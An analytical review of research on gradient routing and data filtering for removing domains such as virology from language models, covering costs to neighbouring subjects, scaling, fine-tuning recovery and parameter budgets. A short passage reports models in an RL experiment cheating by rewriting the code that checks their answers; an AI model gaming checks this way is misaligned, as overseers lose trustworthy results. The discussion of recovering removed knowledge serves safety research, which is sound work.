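Whether those 15 count as damage depends on what people can do with them. If they help only with vaccines, routing has harmed a neighbouring skill. If they would also help someone design a pathogen, the filtered model has kept something dangerous. The loss on vaccine papers rises in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

### Medicine, chemistry and earth science

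The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues tests this most directly. They measured average loss on three subjects close to biology: medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They compared SGTM, which lets articles labelled as biology update only the designated parameters, with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while the strict filter also dropped all articles in the three neighbouring subjects.

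The table shows their compute penalties. A negative penalty is a gain.

| Model | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM after ablation | 99% | 38% | 6% |

The simplest estimates of the loss in neighbouring subjects, 7 points from losing the biology articles and another 31 from routing, both need correcting.

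The weak filter's 7% figure is probably too low. Its model used the training steps it saved on other articles, including some about medicine and chemistry, and it beat the baseline on general knowledge. A rough correction is to divide each model's figure for neighbouring subjects by its figure for general knowledge. For the weak filter, 0.93/1.10 is 0.85, so the neighbouring subjects are 15% behind. For SGTM, 0.62/0.94 is 0.66, or 34% behind. On this measure, routing still more than doubles the damage.

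The 31-point figure probably overstates the unwanted damage. A diabetes article that explains how cells take up glucose is labelled medicine, so the weak filter keeps it and the model learns some biology from it. Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter, which would catch such passages, would hurt the neighbouring subjects more than this one did. SGTM trains on the article too, but its designated neurons may learn the biology, which ablation then deletes. Some of the 31 points may therefore be biology that the developer wanted to remove. We can't tell how much from the loss on medical articles, because that loss covers the biology in them together with everything else.

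Strict filtering looks like a poor tradeoff. Compared with weak filtering, it raised the penalty on biology by one point and the penalty on neighbouring subjects by 60. It did make the biology slightly harder to recover. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, the strictly filtered model took 350 steps to reach the baseline's biology loss, while the weakly filtered model took 325. SGTM also took 350 steps, but its penalty on neighbouring subjects was only a little over half the strict filter's.

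Looser masks reduce the damage to neighbouring subjects, as they did for general knowledge. With 256 designated neurons per layer, the model was only 3% behind the baseline on these subjects before ablation. A medical lab that keeps the biology neurons would therefore lose little performance on medicine. Repeating the experiment with military topics, with history, biography and transportation as the neighbouring subjects, showed similar trends.

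### Two ways to rank the methods

The weak filter produces the finished model with the best medical knowledge, followed by SGTM and then the strict filter. Shilov and colleagues instead hold the loss on the neighbouring subjects equal and compare which model has the least biology knowledge, which puts SGTM first, the weak filter second and the strict filter third.

A model that has barely started training has learned almost no biology, but only because it has learned almost nothing. To avoid mistaking this for successful removal, the researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. About two thirds of the way through its run (0.62/0.93, if the fitted curve also describes progress within a run), the weak filter's model had roughly the same loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science as the finished SGTM model. At that point it had learned less biology than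 it would by the end, but still more than the finished SGTM model.

The ranking also depends on which loss is held equal. At equal loss on general knowledge, SGTM still comes first, but the strict filter moves up to second. The strict filter isn't penalized for dropping the medical articles, because the general-knowledge test covers only culture, geography, history and society.

However, no developer would release the weak filter's model two thirds of the way through training, because the finished model is much better at medicine. SGTM never matched the finished model on the neighbouring subjects, so the two can't be compared at equal performance there. Training SGTM for longer might have closed the gap, but it might also have restored some biology knowledge.

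The two methods also differ less in biology than in medicine. The weakly filtered model predicts biology about as well as an ordinary model with 5% of the compute, and SGTM about as well as one with 1%. The 1% figure is an extrapolation, since it lies below the smallest model used to fit the curve. Judging by this experiment, the weak filter is the better choice for a developer who needs a good medical assistant and can tolerate a little leftover biology. SGTM makes more sense if the leftover biology is the main danger.

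### Routing one word can catch others

Neighbouring knowledge can end up in designated parameters even if nobody routes it there. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text and routed a single token, "California". In layers 6 to 18, gradients from predicting "California" could flow back through only one of the many dimensions of the vector that passes from layer to layer.

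After training, they looked for the tokens whose output vectors lined up best with that dimension. "California" came first, as intended, but "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida" were also near the top. Some of this would probably happen without routing, because American state names tend to have similar vectors in ordinary models.

The researchers count this as a success, since a developer can localize a whole concept by labeling a few words. But the same effect would be a problem for a developer who wanted to remove California and keep Oregon. The experiment didn't measure how much worse the model would do on Oregon if someone deleted the dimension.

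The same team's virology experiment carries a similar risk. Besides "virus" and "vaccine", the 20 routed tokens included "cell", "tumor", "DNA" and "bacteria", which are at least as common in cancer research and general medicine as in virology. After ablation and a little retraining, the loss on general web text nearly recovered, but cancer research is a small part of the web. The experiment did not test medicine separately.

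### Removing one article

Because NULLs gives each Wikipedia article its own combination of sinks, Ghosal and colleagues could follow individual facts. They sorted the facts behind their fill-in-the-blank questions into three groups:

- Shared facts appear in more than one article.
- Unique facts appear in only one article, and a model retrained without that article gets them wrong (a truth ratio below 1).
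- Inferred facts also appear in only one article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway.

In an article about a particular virus, the name of the town where doctors first identified it might be a unique fact. The fact that the virus stores its genes as RNA could be inferred if its close relatives all do the same.

The researchers replaced an article's sinks with those of the closest remaining article, then tested random samples of 200 facts per category. The truth ratios of shared facts hardly changed, but those of most facts found in only one article fell toward zero. The exceptions included the inferred facts, which the retrained model could also predict.

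On average, switching off the sinks matched retraining for all three groups. The retrained model's results on unique and inferred facts are uninformative, because the researchers used that model to define those two groups. The evidence is that NULLs, which were trained on the article, lost the unique facts and kept the inferred ones.

The researchers also tried two methods that fine-tune a finished model to make the article less likely: gradient ascent and negative preference optimization. Both lowered the truth ratios of facts in similar articles about as fast as those of facts in the article itself. They therefore damaged neighbouring knowledge that retraining would have kept. NULLs largely avoided this damage.

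### From one article to a whole field

This is good evidence about removing one article, but much weaker evidence about removing all of virology. If an article on one coronavirus is removed, the model can still use the sinks of an article on another. Removing the whole field would remove those sinks too, and the closest remaining article may be about pneumonia. Many inferred facts would probably disappear.

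Shared facts cause the opposite problem, because a fact that many virology articles repeat may remain in the shared neurons. Keeping that fact counts as preserving neighbouring knowledge in the single-article test, but it is leakage when the target is the whole field.

Permanent deletion makes matters worse. The developer can erase an article's sinks for good by setting their weights to zero. All articles draw their 100 sinks from the same pool of 8,000, so each erasure also takes sinks from other articles. The expected number left to any other article after n erasures is

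100 × (1 − 100/8,000)^n

That leaves 28 sinks after 100 erasures and one after about 370. Erasing a field with thousands of articles would remove nearly all the sinks in the model, along with what the model had learned from individual articles on every other subject. The developer could instead keep the sinks and never activate the field's combinations, but the knowledge would remain in the weights, so this offers no protection if the weights are public.

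A field needs its own sinks from the start of training, as the Harry Potter books had. Ghosal and colleagues say that removing knowledge that doesn't match a source defined before training is an open problem. In the Harry Potter experiment, they grouped the web text into 5,000 topics and treated the books as one more topic. With the books' sinks turned off, the model matched a model trained without the books, both on loss and on questions about them.

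Those questions don't show what happened to similar material, such as other fantasy novels. The researchers also had the model continue the opening words of the first book. With the sinks on, it mentioned Hogwarts. With them off, it wrote about a city council approving an offer, so the output lost the storytelling as well as the wizards. But this is only one sample, and a model never trained on the books might have done the same.

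### Which words become harder to predict?

How much ablation harms a neighbouring subject depends partly on which words it raises the loss on. Suppose 10% of the words in virology papers are specialist terms. If ablation raises the loss on each of those terms by 1, the average loss on virology rises by 0.1, the same as if it raised the loss on every word by 0.1. In medical papers, where perhaps 3% of the words are those terms, the first kind of damage adds only 0.03 to the average loss, but the second still adds 0.1. The first kind would not affect stories about castles, because they contain none of the terms.

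Roland and colleagues shaded each token in their three example sentences by how much its loss rose above the baseline's. With all the modules deleted, loss rose sharply on "expression" and "viral" as well as "latency" in the virology sentence, and on "attack", "misclassify" and "instances" in the cybersecurity sentence. The increase was near zero for grammatical words. Switching the right module back on removed most of the increase. A model trained on filtered data showed the same pattern as the model with its modules deleted.

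The researchers chose these sentences to illustrate the effect and adjusted the colour scale for each one, so the sentences can't show how common the pattern is. Some of the affected words are also common in other fields, such as gene "expression" in cancer research. Deleting the virology module might make that word harder to predict only in sentences about viruses, or in sentences about cancer too. Shading sentences about tumours in the same way would help to find out.

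Shilov and colleagues found moderate increases across many biology tokens, which is compatible with damage confined to specialist words. Biology articles are full of species names and technical terms, so such damage could affect a large share of the tokens.

In the virology experiment of Cloud and colleagues, loss on virology text remained elevated after retraining, and the increase was almost as large when they left out the 20 routed tokens. The damage therefore went well beyond those tokens. It probably affected mainly other virology terms, because loss on general web text rose much less.

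Specialist words therefore seem to take most of the damage, but none of these analyses covers medical writing.

### How close were the domains?

Routing probably does more damage to retained skills when the target domain is closer to them. The existing experiments vary widely in closeness, but they also differ in other ways, so the effect of closeness is hard to isolate.

| Experiment | Removed text | Closest text kept | What they have in common |
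|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual stories (Shilov and colleagues) | Spanish stories | The same stories in English | Plots and meanings, but little vocabulary |
| Children's stories (Cloud and colleagues) | Stories that mention trees, forests or woodland | All other stories | Style and nearly all vocabulary |
| Wikipedia (Shilov and colleagues) | Biology articles | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Many facts and some technical terms |
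| Web text (Cloud and colleagues) | Virology, identified by 20 tokens | Web pages on medicine and general biology | Some facts and many technical terms |

The format of a document can also affect the loss, so Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in their general data and prepared them in the same way as the virology papers. A high loss on virology would then reflect its content and not its citation style.

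Even with an agreed measure of closeness, these results wouldn't show how the loss changes with closeness, because the experiments differed in other ways. The share of text removed ranged from 3.7% for biology to about 60% for Spanish. The models ranged from 28 million to 700 million parameters, and the two teams masked different things. SGTM's performance on English fell by the equivalent of about a fifth of its training in the first experiment, and its performance on general knowledge fell by the equivalent of 6% in the third. The greater loss on English could come from the closeness of the Spanish and English stories or from the amount of Spanish removed.

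A filtered model's score on the domain it never saw is an imperfect measure of closeness, because it depends both on how much of the same material the model can learn from other text and on how much the baseline learned about the domain. The filtered models' compute ratios were 0.78 for the story topics of Roland and colleagues, 0.53 for their dual-use domains and 0.05 for Wikipedia biology. Each dual-use domain was only 0.25% of the training text, so the baseline had little chance to outperform a model that saw none of it. The gap between 0.53 and 0.05 therefore doesn't show that virology is ten times as close to web text as biology is to the rest of Wikipedia.

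The best evidence comes from within the SGTM experiment, where the method, model and removed text stay the same. The penalty was 99% on biology, 38% on the neighbouring subjects and 6% on general knowledge, so closer subjects lost more. But three groups are too few to show how the penalty changes with distance from biology, and nobody measured that distance. The tests also left out physics, mathematics and computing, which are among the 64 topics in Wikipedia's classifier. Separate results for each topic, from both SGTM and the filtered models, would give a rough curve for this one removal.

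A cleaner experiment would use invented diseases. One set of documents would describe how the pathogens work, and another would describe how doctors treat the illnesses. Researchers would vary the share of facts that appear in both sets, from none to all, while keeping the amount of text, the model size and the number of designated neurons fixed. At each level of overlap, they would train a routed model and a filtered one. The difference between the two models' losses on the treatment documents would show how much loss routing adds compared with filtering.

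### Can every skill be separated?

A more basic objection to all of these methods is that training can influence where a model stores a fact, but not what people can do with it. Knowing how a virus evades the immune system helps with designing a vaccine and with making the virus more dangerous. If both uses need the same knowledge, a developer who removes it to prevent the harmful use also loses the beneficial one.

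Roland and colleagues write that clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method" if the capabilities to remove overlap substantially with the ones to keep. Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem that also affects data filtering. Cloud and colleagues had earlier said that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claimed only that routing might offer a better trade-off.

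The objection holds for knowledge that both uses need, but some entanglement comes only from the way networks learn. Ordinary training stores virology and grammar in the same parameters, although writing a sentence doesn't require virology. Routing can reduce this kind of entanglement, and it can sometimes separate abilities that filtering can't, as Cloud and colleagues showed with handwritten digits.

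An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. In one experiment, five of the ten digits were filtered out of an autoencoder's training data, but its 32 numbers still contained enough information to reconstruct those digits accurately, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

The researchers then trained on all ten digits, routing 0 to 4 to one half of the list of numbers encoding each image and 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty on large values. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The full list could still be used to reconstruct all ten. The second half seems to contain only the information needed for 5 to 9, so it might also work badly for letters, which use the same strokes, but the researchers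 didn't test this.

If a vaccine lab is given the virology module, it avoids the loss from ablation, but people without special access, such as medical students and family doctors, do not. As an alternative to ablation, Cloud and colleagues suggest keeping the module and watching for strong activity in it as a sign that someone is using the dangerous capability. But questions about vaccines would probably activate the module too, so the monitor could flag legitimate questions.

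They also hope that routing could isolate a narrower set of capabilities than filtering can. The SGTM experiment removed all articles labelled as biology, which is far more than a developer worried about weapons would need to. If the danger lies in a few specialist laboratory techniques, the loss in medicine from removing only those might be much smaller than 38%. If it lies in combining facts that every biology student learns, removing a few techniques won't be enough, and a broader removal will also remove much of medicine.

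## Does the cost shrink as models grow?

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. After the modules for certain domains were removed, larger models fell further behind the all-data baseline on those domains. On general text, models of every size stayed close to the baseline, but the small gap did not clearly shrink as models grew. The growing gap on removed domains suggests that removal works better in larger models, but only the gap on general text measures lost capability.

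### The seven sizes

Each model trained on about 20 tokens of general text per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed compute budget for an ordinary model. The four target domains together always came to 1% of the general text, and each module was about a tenth as wide as the MLP it joined. The compute column gives estimates from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Parameters | General tokens | Tokens per target domain | Compute (FLOPs) | Runs per method |
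|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 2.4 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 |
| 100 million | 2.1 billion | 5.3 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |
| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 20 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 3 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 40 million | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 3 |
| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 101 million | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 249 million | 3 × 10²¹ | 1 |

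The researchers tested one configuration at each size, with the virology module on and the cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code modules deleted. They compared it with a filtered model trained on general text and virology.

The paper plots the compute ratios for all seven model sizes without printing the values, but it gives numbers for three of the sizes in related experiments. On the removed domains, GRAM's ratio was about 0.70 at 200 million parameters and 0.54 at 800 million. On general text, it was 0.94 and 0.96 at those sizes. These figures come from runs with one kind of text per update, but the 800-million-parameter model also saw more target-domain text, and its figures are averages over five configurations. At 400 million parameters, the ratios were 0.60 and 0.96, but that model had smaller modules, updates that mixed kinds of text, and labels on only half of its training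 data. Between 200 million and 800 million parameters, the drop of 0.16 on the removed domains is much too large to be chance, while the rise of 0.02 on general text could easily be.

### Why the removed domains fall further behind

Filtered models showed the same trend on the removed domains, although their training blocked no gradients. The trend must therefore come mostly from withholding the text, so it provides little evidence about whether routing reduces capability less as models grow.

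Roland and colleagues speculate that small models mostly learn general features of language, such as grammar and common words. They can learn these from web text, so they lose little if they never see a nuclear physics paper. A larger baseline model has already learned these features and improves by learning facts about nuclear physics, which the filtered model cannot learn.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the compute ratio. Suppose a small baseline reaches a loss of 4.00 on nuclear physics papers and a filtered model of the same size reaches 4.10. At a much larger size, the losses are 2.60 and 2.85. If loss is proportional to compute^(−0.1), the filtered model's compute ratio falls from 0.78 to 0.40.

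But the filtered model's loss has fallen from 4.10 to 2.85. The large model trained without nuclear physics papers predicts them far better than the small model trained with them.

In the real experiment, the ablated 800-million-parameter model had a ratio of 0.543, which means it predicted the removed domains about as well as its baseline did after 8.7 billion tokens. The 400-million-parameter baseline trained on 8 billion tokens. So deleting the modules probably left the larger model at least as good at predicting the removed domains as a complete model half its size. This comparison is approximate because the smaller model had finished training, including the final drop in learning rate.

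In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues warn that bigger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. That matters to a developer worried about weapons, because a model ten times larger may fall further behind its own baseline and still be more useful to an attacker than the smaller one. Loss isn't enough to tell whether it is more useful, because a lower loss could come from knowing more dangerous facts or from being better at predicting ordinary scientific prose.

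Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but partly because the attack shrank relative to the original training text. Each attack used about half a million tokens per removed domain, which was 22% of the domain's original training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. The result has some practical meaning because a real attacker might also have a fixed stock of documents, but an attacker whose resources grow with the model would probably recover more of the removed knowledge.

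Roland and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract, when their largest model had 2 billion parameters, that their method's advantages "improve when scaled". In the full paper, they claim more cautiously that GRAM closely tracks filtering at every size.

### Should the general cost fall?

The experiment's design gives some reason to expect the capability cost to stay flat as models grow. The target domains were the same share of the data at every size, so blocking their gradients withheld about the same share of text from the core. The target-domain text that the researchers added also displaced a similar share of general text. Losing 2% of the training text should be roughly equivalent to losing 2% of the compute, whether the model is small or large. Other causes of the cost, such as interference from the modules, could grow or shrink with size.

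In practice, the share of data withheld from the core might fall as models grow. If virology stayed at 0.25% of the data, a run on 15 trillion tokens would need about 38 billion tokens of virology, which may be more than exists. A developer who ran out of virology papers but kept adding general text would withhold a smaller and smaller share. Holding the share at 1% makes the seven model sizes easier to compare, but the experiment can't test this possibility.

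Whether the penalty shrinks also depends on whether we measure it in loss or in compute. On the curve from the earlier worked example, wasting 6% of the compute raises the model's loss by 0.022. For a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute, wasting 6% raises it by only 0.003, because that model has much less reducible loss left. Users of the larger model would probably notice less difference, but its developer would still waste 6% of a much bigger compute budget.

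### Problems with the largest runs

The 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter results matter most for predicting what happens in larger models, but they are also the least reliable because each method was run only once at those sizes. At 800 million parameters, three GRAM runs gave a 90% interval of ±0.042 on general text, which implies that single runs typically differ from their average by about 0.025. The baseline at the two largest sizes is also a single run, so chance affects the standard against which the other methods are measured.

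The training procedure also changed at 5 billion parameters. At that size, every method mixed different kinds of text within each update, while at smaller sizes only the baseline did. The same change at 200 million parameters raised GRAM's general ratio by 0.05, more than the gap between GRAM and the baseline at 800 million. An improvement between 2 billion and 5 billion parameters could therefore come from the batching rather than the model's size.

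The 2-billion-parameter model may have the opposite problem. Unmixed updates do more harm when each update has more pieces, and this model's updates contained twice as many sequences as those of the 800-million-parameter model. The batching probably hurt the larger model more, unless the team spread the sequences over more processors.

Comparing GRAM with the filtered model of the same size avoids much of this problem, because both used the same batching. GRAM did slightly worse on general text at all seven sizes, and the gap showed no clear trend as the models grew.

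At 5 billion parameters, the change in batching raised GRAM's ratio on virology, a kept domain, well above the trend from the smaller models. The researchers had been showing GRAM extra virology text to make up for the unmixed updates, and they didn't remove the extra text when they fixed the batching. They drew a dotted line on their plot to show where they think the ratio would have been with better settings, which is close to the filtered model's ratio.

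This explanation is plausible because, at 200 million parameters, mixing the updates raised GRAM's kept-domain ratio by 0.36 without any extra text. But the researchers did not retrain the 5-billion-parameter model, so the dotted line is a guess. The extra virology text also displaced some general text, so the model's general ratio is probably a little too low.

Poor tuning could also explain some of GRAM's measured drop in capability. The researchers searched for the best learning rates and batch sizes in ordinary models with 50 million to 400 million parameters, then extended the trend to larger sizes. They used the same values for GRAM, which would be poorly tuned if the best settings for routed and ordinary models diverge as size grows.

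A rough calculation suggests that these runs can't show whether the cost shrinks at the scale of the largest commercial models. If runs at every size vary as much as those at 800 million parameters, and the general cost changes by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, then seven sizes determine that amount only to within about ±0.9 percentage points. The largest commercial models have used more than 100,000 times as much compute as the 5-billion-parameter run. Over that range of five tenfold increases, a cost of 4% could disappear or more than double without contradicting the data. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation ignores the change in batching.

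### Leakage falls in small models

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM at four sizes, from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and found that leakage fell as the models grew. They used the bilingual stories and deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, so that it trained the whole network. They then measured how much knowledge from that text remained after ablation.

To measure this, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve relating the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. They then found the point on the curve that matched the ablated SGTM model's loss:

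leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens SGTM saw

In one run, 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from any Spanish that the filter misses.

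For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more at every level of labelling. The researchers kept the number of designated neurons and heads fixed, so larger models leaked less even though a smaller share of each layer was designated.

Size may not be the only reason the larger models leaked less. They also trained on more text, which gave the designated neurons more labelled Spanish to learn from. Spanish text could always update the embeddings, which made up about 83% of the parameters in the smallest model but 40% in the largest. The smallest model may have leaked more partly because routing protected a smaller share of its parameters.

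Lower leakage doesn't imply a lower general cost, because leakage is calculated from the loss on Spanish, while the general cost is the increase in loss on English. A network that learned nothing would have almost no leakage. Leakage can even fall as the general cost rises. When Roland and colleagues blocked more of the updates to GRAM's core in their story model, the model retained less of the removed topics but got worse at general stories.

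A weak model can also make leakage look lower than it is. The ordinary models used for the curve learned English normally. If SGTM has made a model worse at language in general, its loss on Spanish will be higher too, and on the curve a higher loss corresponds to having seen less Spanish.

Falling leakage could still reduce the general penalty indirectly. If larger models separate the domains more easily, a developer could block fewer updates and remove just as much of the target knowledge. Shilov and colleagues didn't test this. They trained ordinary Wikipedia models at four sizes but measured SGTM's general compute penalty only at the largest, 254 million parameters.

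### What 6% would mean for a frontier model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. If routing cost 6% of that, the loss would be

0.06 × 5 × 10²⁶ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So an overhead that looks like a small percentage in a research paper could mean more extra compute for a frontier developer than GPT-4's entire training used.

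Nobody has shown that the 6% holds at Grok 4's scale. Grok 4's training run took about 65 million times as much compute as the run in which Shilov and colleagues measured it, and about 170,000 times as much as GRAM's largest run. The seven GRAM sizes that Roland and colleagues tested span a factor of about 10,000 in compute, so predicting the capability cost for Grok 4 means extrapolating further than the whole range they measured.

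The 6% figure may be too high. Shilov and colleagues say their target domain, at about 4% of the training tokens, was probably more common than dangerous material is in real data. In the GRAM runs with 200 million parameters, routing itself accounted for about one percentage point of the general loss when the baseline used the same batching, although this figure comes from single runs. Even 1% of Grok 4's training compute would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4.

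The calculation also treats the whole run as pretraining. If half the compute went to reinforcement learning and routing wasted none of it, the 6% would apply only to the other half, for a loss of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, somewhat less than GPT-4's total. But larger runs need more processors and more complicated software, and these figures don't include any slowdown that routing might cause in that software.

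### After pretraining

Roland and colleagues published their results in July 2026, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a larger run that routes knowledge during pretraining since then. No one has reported how the general cost changes after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, or after reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues list instruction-tuning a GRAM model as an open problem.

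It isn't obvious how a developer should tune such a model to follow instructions. Tuning each of the 16 configurations separately would lose much of the convenience of a single run, while tuning the core alone might leave the modules poorly matched to it. If the examples include answers about viruses, the developer also has to decide whether to let the core learn from them. Doing so could put some virology back into the core, but blocking those updates could make the public version worse at following instructions about medicine.

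Instruction tuning might also reduce the general cost by repairing some of the damage from routing. Cloud and colleagues similarly repaired most of the damage from ablation in their virology model with a little extra training on general text. But tuning would not easily replace knowledge that the core missed during pretraining.

The nearest evidence comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, which describes experiments on using routing to remove cheating. The models had up to 32 billion parameters, over six times as many as the largest GRAM model.

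One experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles. The model also had to return the code that checked its answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the check. After the researchers deleted the parameters meant for cheating, the model almost never cheated. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

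A control with the same added parameters and the same deletion, but trained without routing, solved about as many puzzles as the routed model but still cheated about 22% of the time. So in this experiment, blocking gradients had no visible effect on performance at the intended task.

In another experiment, Qwen3-32B was trained on recorded coding sessions, some of which contained cheating. The routed model solved as many problems as a model trained on sessions with all the cheating filtered out, and it never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to.

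These results are encouraging for routing after pretraining, but they don't show that a model of this size could have virology routed during pretraining with little loss of general capability. The researchers started with finished models and froze all the original parameters, so the masks affected only small sets of new ones. The original network had already learned grammar and chemistry, so routing couldn't interfere with that learning. The tests also measured success at a particular task, which might not reveal a general loss equivalent to a few per cent of compute.

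## How many parameters must be set aside?

Before training, the developer has to choose how many parameters to reserve for each target domain. If too few are reserved for virology, for example, they can't store everything in the virology papers. Under strict routing, the model never learns the rest and is poor at virology. If some virology text also trains the shared parameters, part of the knowledge that doesn't fit can end up there and survive ablation.

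Setting aside too many parameters also causes problems. Taking them from the existing network leaves fewer for everything else. Adding new ones keeps the shared part at full size, but the model needs more memory, and more computation whenever a module is on.

### The budgets in use

In their Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each of the 16 layers. Each neuron has 2,048 weights, half leading in and half leading out, so 64 neurons have about 131,000 weights, the same number as one head. Across all the layers, the reserved heads and neurons have 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model.

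The table compares this budget with others. The parameter shares are calculated from layer sizes and are relative to the all-data baseline.

| Experiment | Reserved per layer for each domain | Where the parameters came from | Share of parameters | Domain's share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, bilingual stories | 1 of 32 heads, 64 of 2,048 neurons | Existing network | 1.8% | 60% |
| SGTM, Wikipedia | 1 of 32 heads, 64 of 4,096 neurons | Existing network | 1.7% | 3.7% |
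| GRAM, children's stories | 192 neurons beside a core of 1,856 | Partly existing, partly added | 6% | about 2% |
| GRAM, dual-use text (800 million parameters) | 640 neurons beside a core of 6,400 | Added | 6% | 0.25% |
| GRAM, half the labels missing (400 million parameters) | about 61 neurons beside a core of about 4,620 | Existing network | 0.7% | 0.25% |

The number of parameters set aside for a topic had little relation to the amount of text about it. Biology had less than half the parameters that its share of Wikipedia would suggest, while virology in the 800-million-parameter model had about 25 times as many as its share would suggest. That model's four modules together contain 197 million parameters, so the complete model stores about 25% more parameters than the baseline.

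Spanish had by far the smallest parameter budget relative to its amount of text. But Shilov and colleagues evaluated the bilingual model after ablation, so a budget too small to learn Spanish well would not have hurt its results.

### Carved out or added

If an ordinary model has the best balance of size and training text, cutting 1% of its parameters raises the loss about as much as cutting 1% of its training compute. By this estimate, the 1.7% of parameters that SGTM sets aside can account for less than two percentage points of its 6% compute penalty on general knowledge.

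The rule probably overstates the damage. In the children's stories experiment, Roland and colleagues narrowed the core, which removed about 6% of the model's parameters. In the version whose modules never ran on general text, the ablated model lost only about 2% of the baseline's compute from all causes. That estimate is uncertain by about three percentage points, but a 6% loss from the narrower core alone looks unlikely.

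Added modules can also lower general performance, because they use compute that could otherwise go toward a longer training run. In the 800-million-parameter model, whose modules were a tenth as wide as the core, keeping total compute equal shortened the training run by about 1.4%. Modules half as wide as the core would have shortened it by about 6.5%.

A developer with enough memory for a billion parameters could instead train an ordinary model of that size. It would probably beat the 800-million-parameter baseline, but it would take about 25% more compute per token, during training and in use. GRAM's budget therefore looks better suited to a developer who is short of compute than to one who is short of memory.

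For these reasons, the experiments can't be placed on one curve relating general loss to the share of parameters reserved. Raising that share from 2% to 10% would shrink the shared part of an SGTM model, so its general loss should rise even if routing itself did no harm. In GRAM's dual-use model, the core would stay the same size and the stored model would grow. The story model's core is narrower than the baseline's MLP, but its four modules make the complete model about 18% larger. Cloud and colleagues added neurons to their story model and deleted them after training, which returned the model to its original size. The experiments also differ in their masks and target domains.

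### From 4 domains to 20

Cloud and colleagues suspected that simple attempts to give many concepts their own regions of a network would lead to a high training loss. Roland and colleagues tested this with up to 20 regions in the story model. They made the first 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 topics in alphabetical order removable. Those topics always made up 20% of the training tokens in total, so each topic's share fell from 5% with 4 topics to 1% with 20. At most one module was on at a time, so a training step needed no more computation with 20 modules than with 4.

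The compute ratio stayed near 0.88 on general stories and between 0.89 and 0.91 on kept topics. Removal got somewhat worse, with the ratio on removed topics rising from about 0.65 to 0.74, and from about 0.71 to 0.84 after brief fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues attribute this to each module having less text from which to learn its topic.

Assuming each module kept its width of 192 neurons, 20 modules contain about 31 million parameters, which makes the complete model more than twice the size of the baseline. So the number of stored parameters seems to have little effect on general performance, as long as most of them are off at any one time.

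But 0.88 is clearly lower than the 0.94 in the main story experiment. The number of topics can't explain the gap, because the ratio was already about 0.88 with four topics, the same number as in the main experiment. The amount of routed text is a better explanation. In the main experiment, the four topics made up about 8% of the stories, and the core skipped 70% of their batches, or about 6% of all training. With 20% of the text routed, the core skipped 14% of all training.

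In the experiment that varied the auxiliary spread, preventing the core from learning from about 8% of the batches lowered the general ratio by 7 points. This suggests that routing an additional 8% of the text is enough to explain the difference of about 6 points here.

The match may be partly coincidence. General stories also fell from about 92% of the training text to 80%, and Roland and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the baseline on the new mixture. If they used the original baseline, it was trained on more general stories than the routed models were, which would also lower the ratio.

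The sweep also provides a weak test of module width. Each module had five times as much text to learn from with 4 topics as with 20, yet performance on the kept topics barely changed. If 192 neurons were too few for 5% of the text, performance should have improved as each module's share shrank. But a module with less text also gets less training, which could have cancelled out the benefit.

### Smaller modules when labels are missing

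When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels from a 400-million-parameter model, they reduced the core MLP to 95% of the baseline's width and each of the four modules to 1.25%, for a total of 100%. They report that this change was necessary for good performance but do not explain why.

The rule for unlabelled text suggests two reasons for using smaller modules. The core and every module run on this text. With four modules of the usual width, the unlabelled half of the training text would pass through an MLP about 40% wider than the baseline's, and training would have to be about 10% shorter to use the same compute. With the smaller modules, an unlabelled batch takes no more computation than in the baseline.

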